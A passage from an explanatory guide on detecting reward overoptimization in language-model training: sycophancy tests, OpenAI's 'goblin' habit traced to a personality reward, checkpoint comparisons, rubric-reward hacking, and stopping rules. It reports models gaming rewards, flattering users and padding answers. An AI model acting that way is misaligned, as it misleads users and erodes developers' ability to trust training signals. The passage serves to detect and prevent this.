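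OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials go well. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

Some side effects of a reward are too minor to notice in a single answer. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

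To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit of using them also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and some of the affected answers were included in later training data. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

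### Checks to run at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy that the developer saves partway through training. People can compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the best earlier one, on prompts that training didn't use and without knowing which model wrote which answer. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Some prompts should be ones where pleasing the user conflicts with helping them, such as a message from someone who wants praise for a reckless plan.

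Someone should also read a sample of the highest-scoring answers and track length, formatting and common phrases across all the answers. If a feature becomes more common, the developer can repeat OpenAI's goblin test by comparing the rewards for answers to the same prompt with and without that feature.

A second automatic score, which the policy isn't trained to raise, can cover many more answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with rubric rewards and then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same criteria. With the weak GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. At the first medical checkpoint, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. This share later rose to 65%, but it stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier.

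The second score should also use different criteria. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the answers of a medical policy trained with the stronger verifier to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric weight in the training data rewarded answers for including something, so the policy could gain little reward by leaving anything out.

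When a second judge is used to check a model trained on the first judge's scores, both judges should score the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026) checked a trained model by generating new answers and grading them with a different judge. The result agreed in direction with the training reward, but the paper considers it inconclusive because the answers and the judge had both changed.

A developer can also check whether the reward model still agrees with people by collecting their votes on the current policy's answers. Votes on an earlier checkpoint's answers are a poor substitute, because the reward model's accuracy may change as the answers do. If agreement has fallen, the developer can add the new votes to the training data and retrain the reward model.

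Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of doing this in k equal rounds, with fresh labels before each, as an extra gain of

β × d × log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, moving a distance of 4 in one round gives a gain of 1.23, while two rounds of 2 give a total of 2.61. The two-round figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Fresh labels won't correct a bias that the labelers share.

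### When to stop

A stopping rule works best if the developer sets it before training, before a rising score gives them a reason to continue. One reasonable rule is to stop when two checkpoints in a row fail to win at least half of the human comparisons against the best earlier one. The table illustrates this rule with invented figures.

| Checkpoint | Training reward | Second score | Human win rate against best earlier checkpoint | Reward model's agreement with new labels |
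|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 58% | 74% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 55% | 71% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 49% | 64% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 44% | 57% |

Based on the training reward alone, the developer would choose checkpoint 4. Under the rule, the developer stops at checkpoint 4 and keeps checkpoint 2. This takes 1,600 human comparisons, about half the number of votes in the MT-Bench study.

Waiting for a second failure guards against bad luck. If people prefer a new checkpoint 53% of the time, it will lose in a sample of 400 comparisons about 11% of the time. Two such checkpoints in a row will both lose only about 1% of the time, if each test uses fresh prompts. The developer should then compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model on a new set of prompts, because the winner of several noisy tests probably scored well partly by luck.

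For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak verifier, the training reward never showed when to stop. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with that verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The signal still needs testing against human preferences, since the panel consisted of language models, and it can't detect an incomplete rubric.

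DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a simpler precaution. The company used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because a policy is more likely to exploit a model-based reward the longer it trains. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, it had people create examples for supervised training and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but it can't adapt if overoptimization begins earlier than expected.

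DeepSeek's published results also show why the choice of a second score matters. The final round of reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6% and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its scores on three mathematics tests rose by less than 2 points each. LLM judges score both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, so those large gains alone can't show how much of the improvement people would notice.
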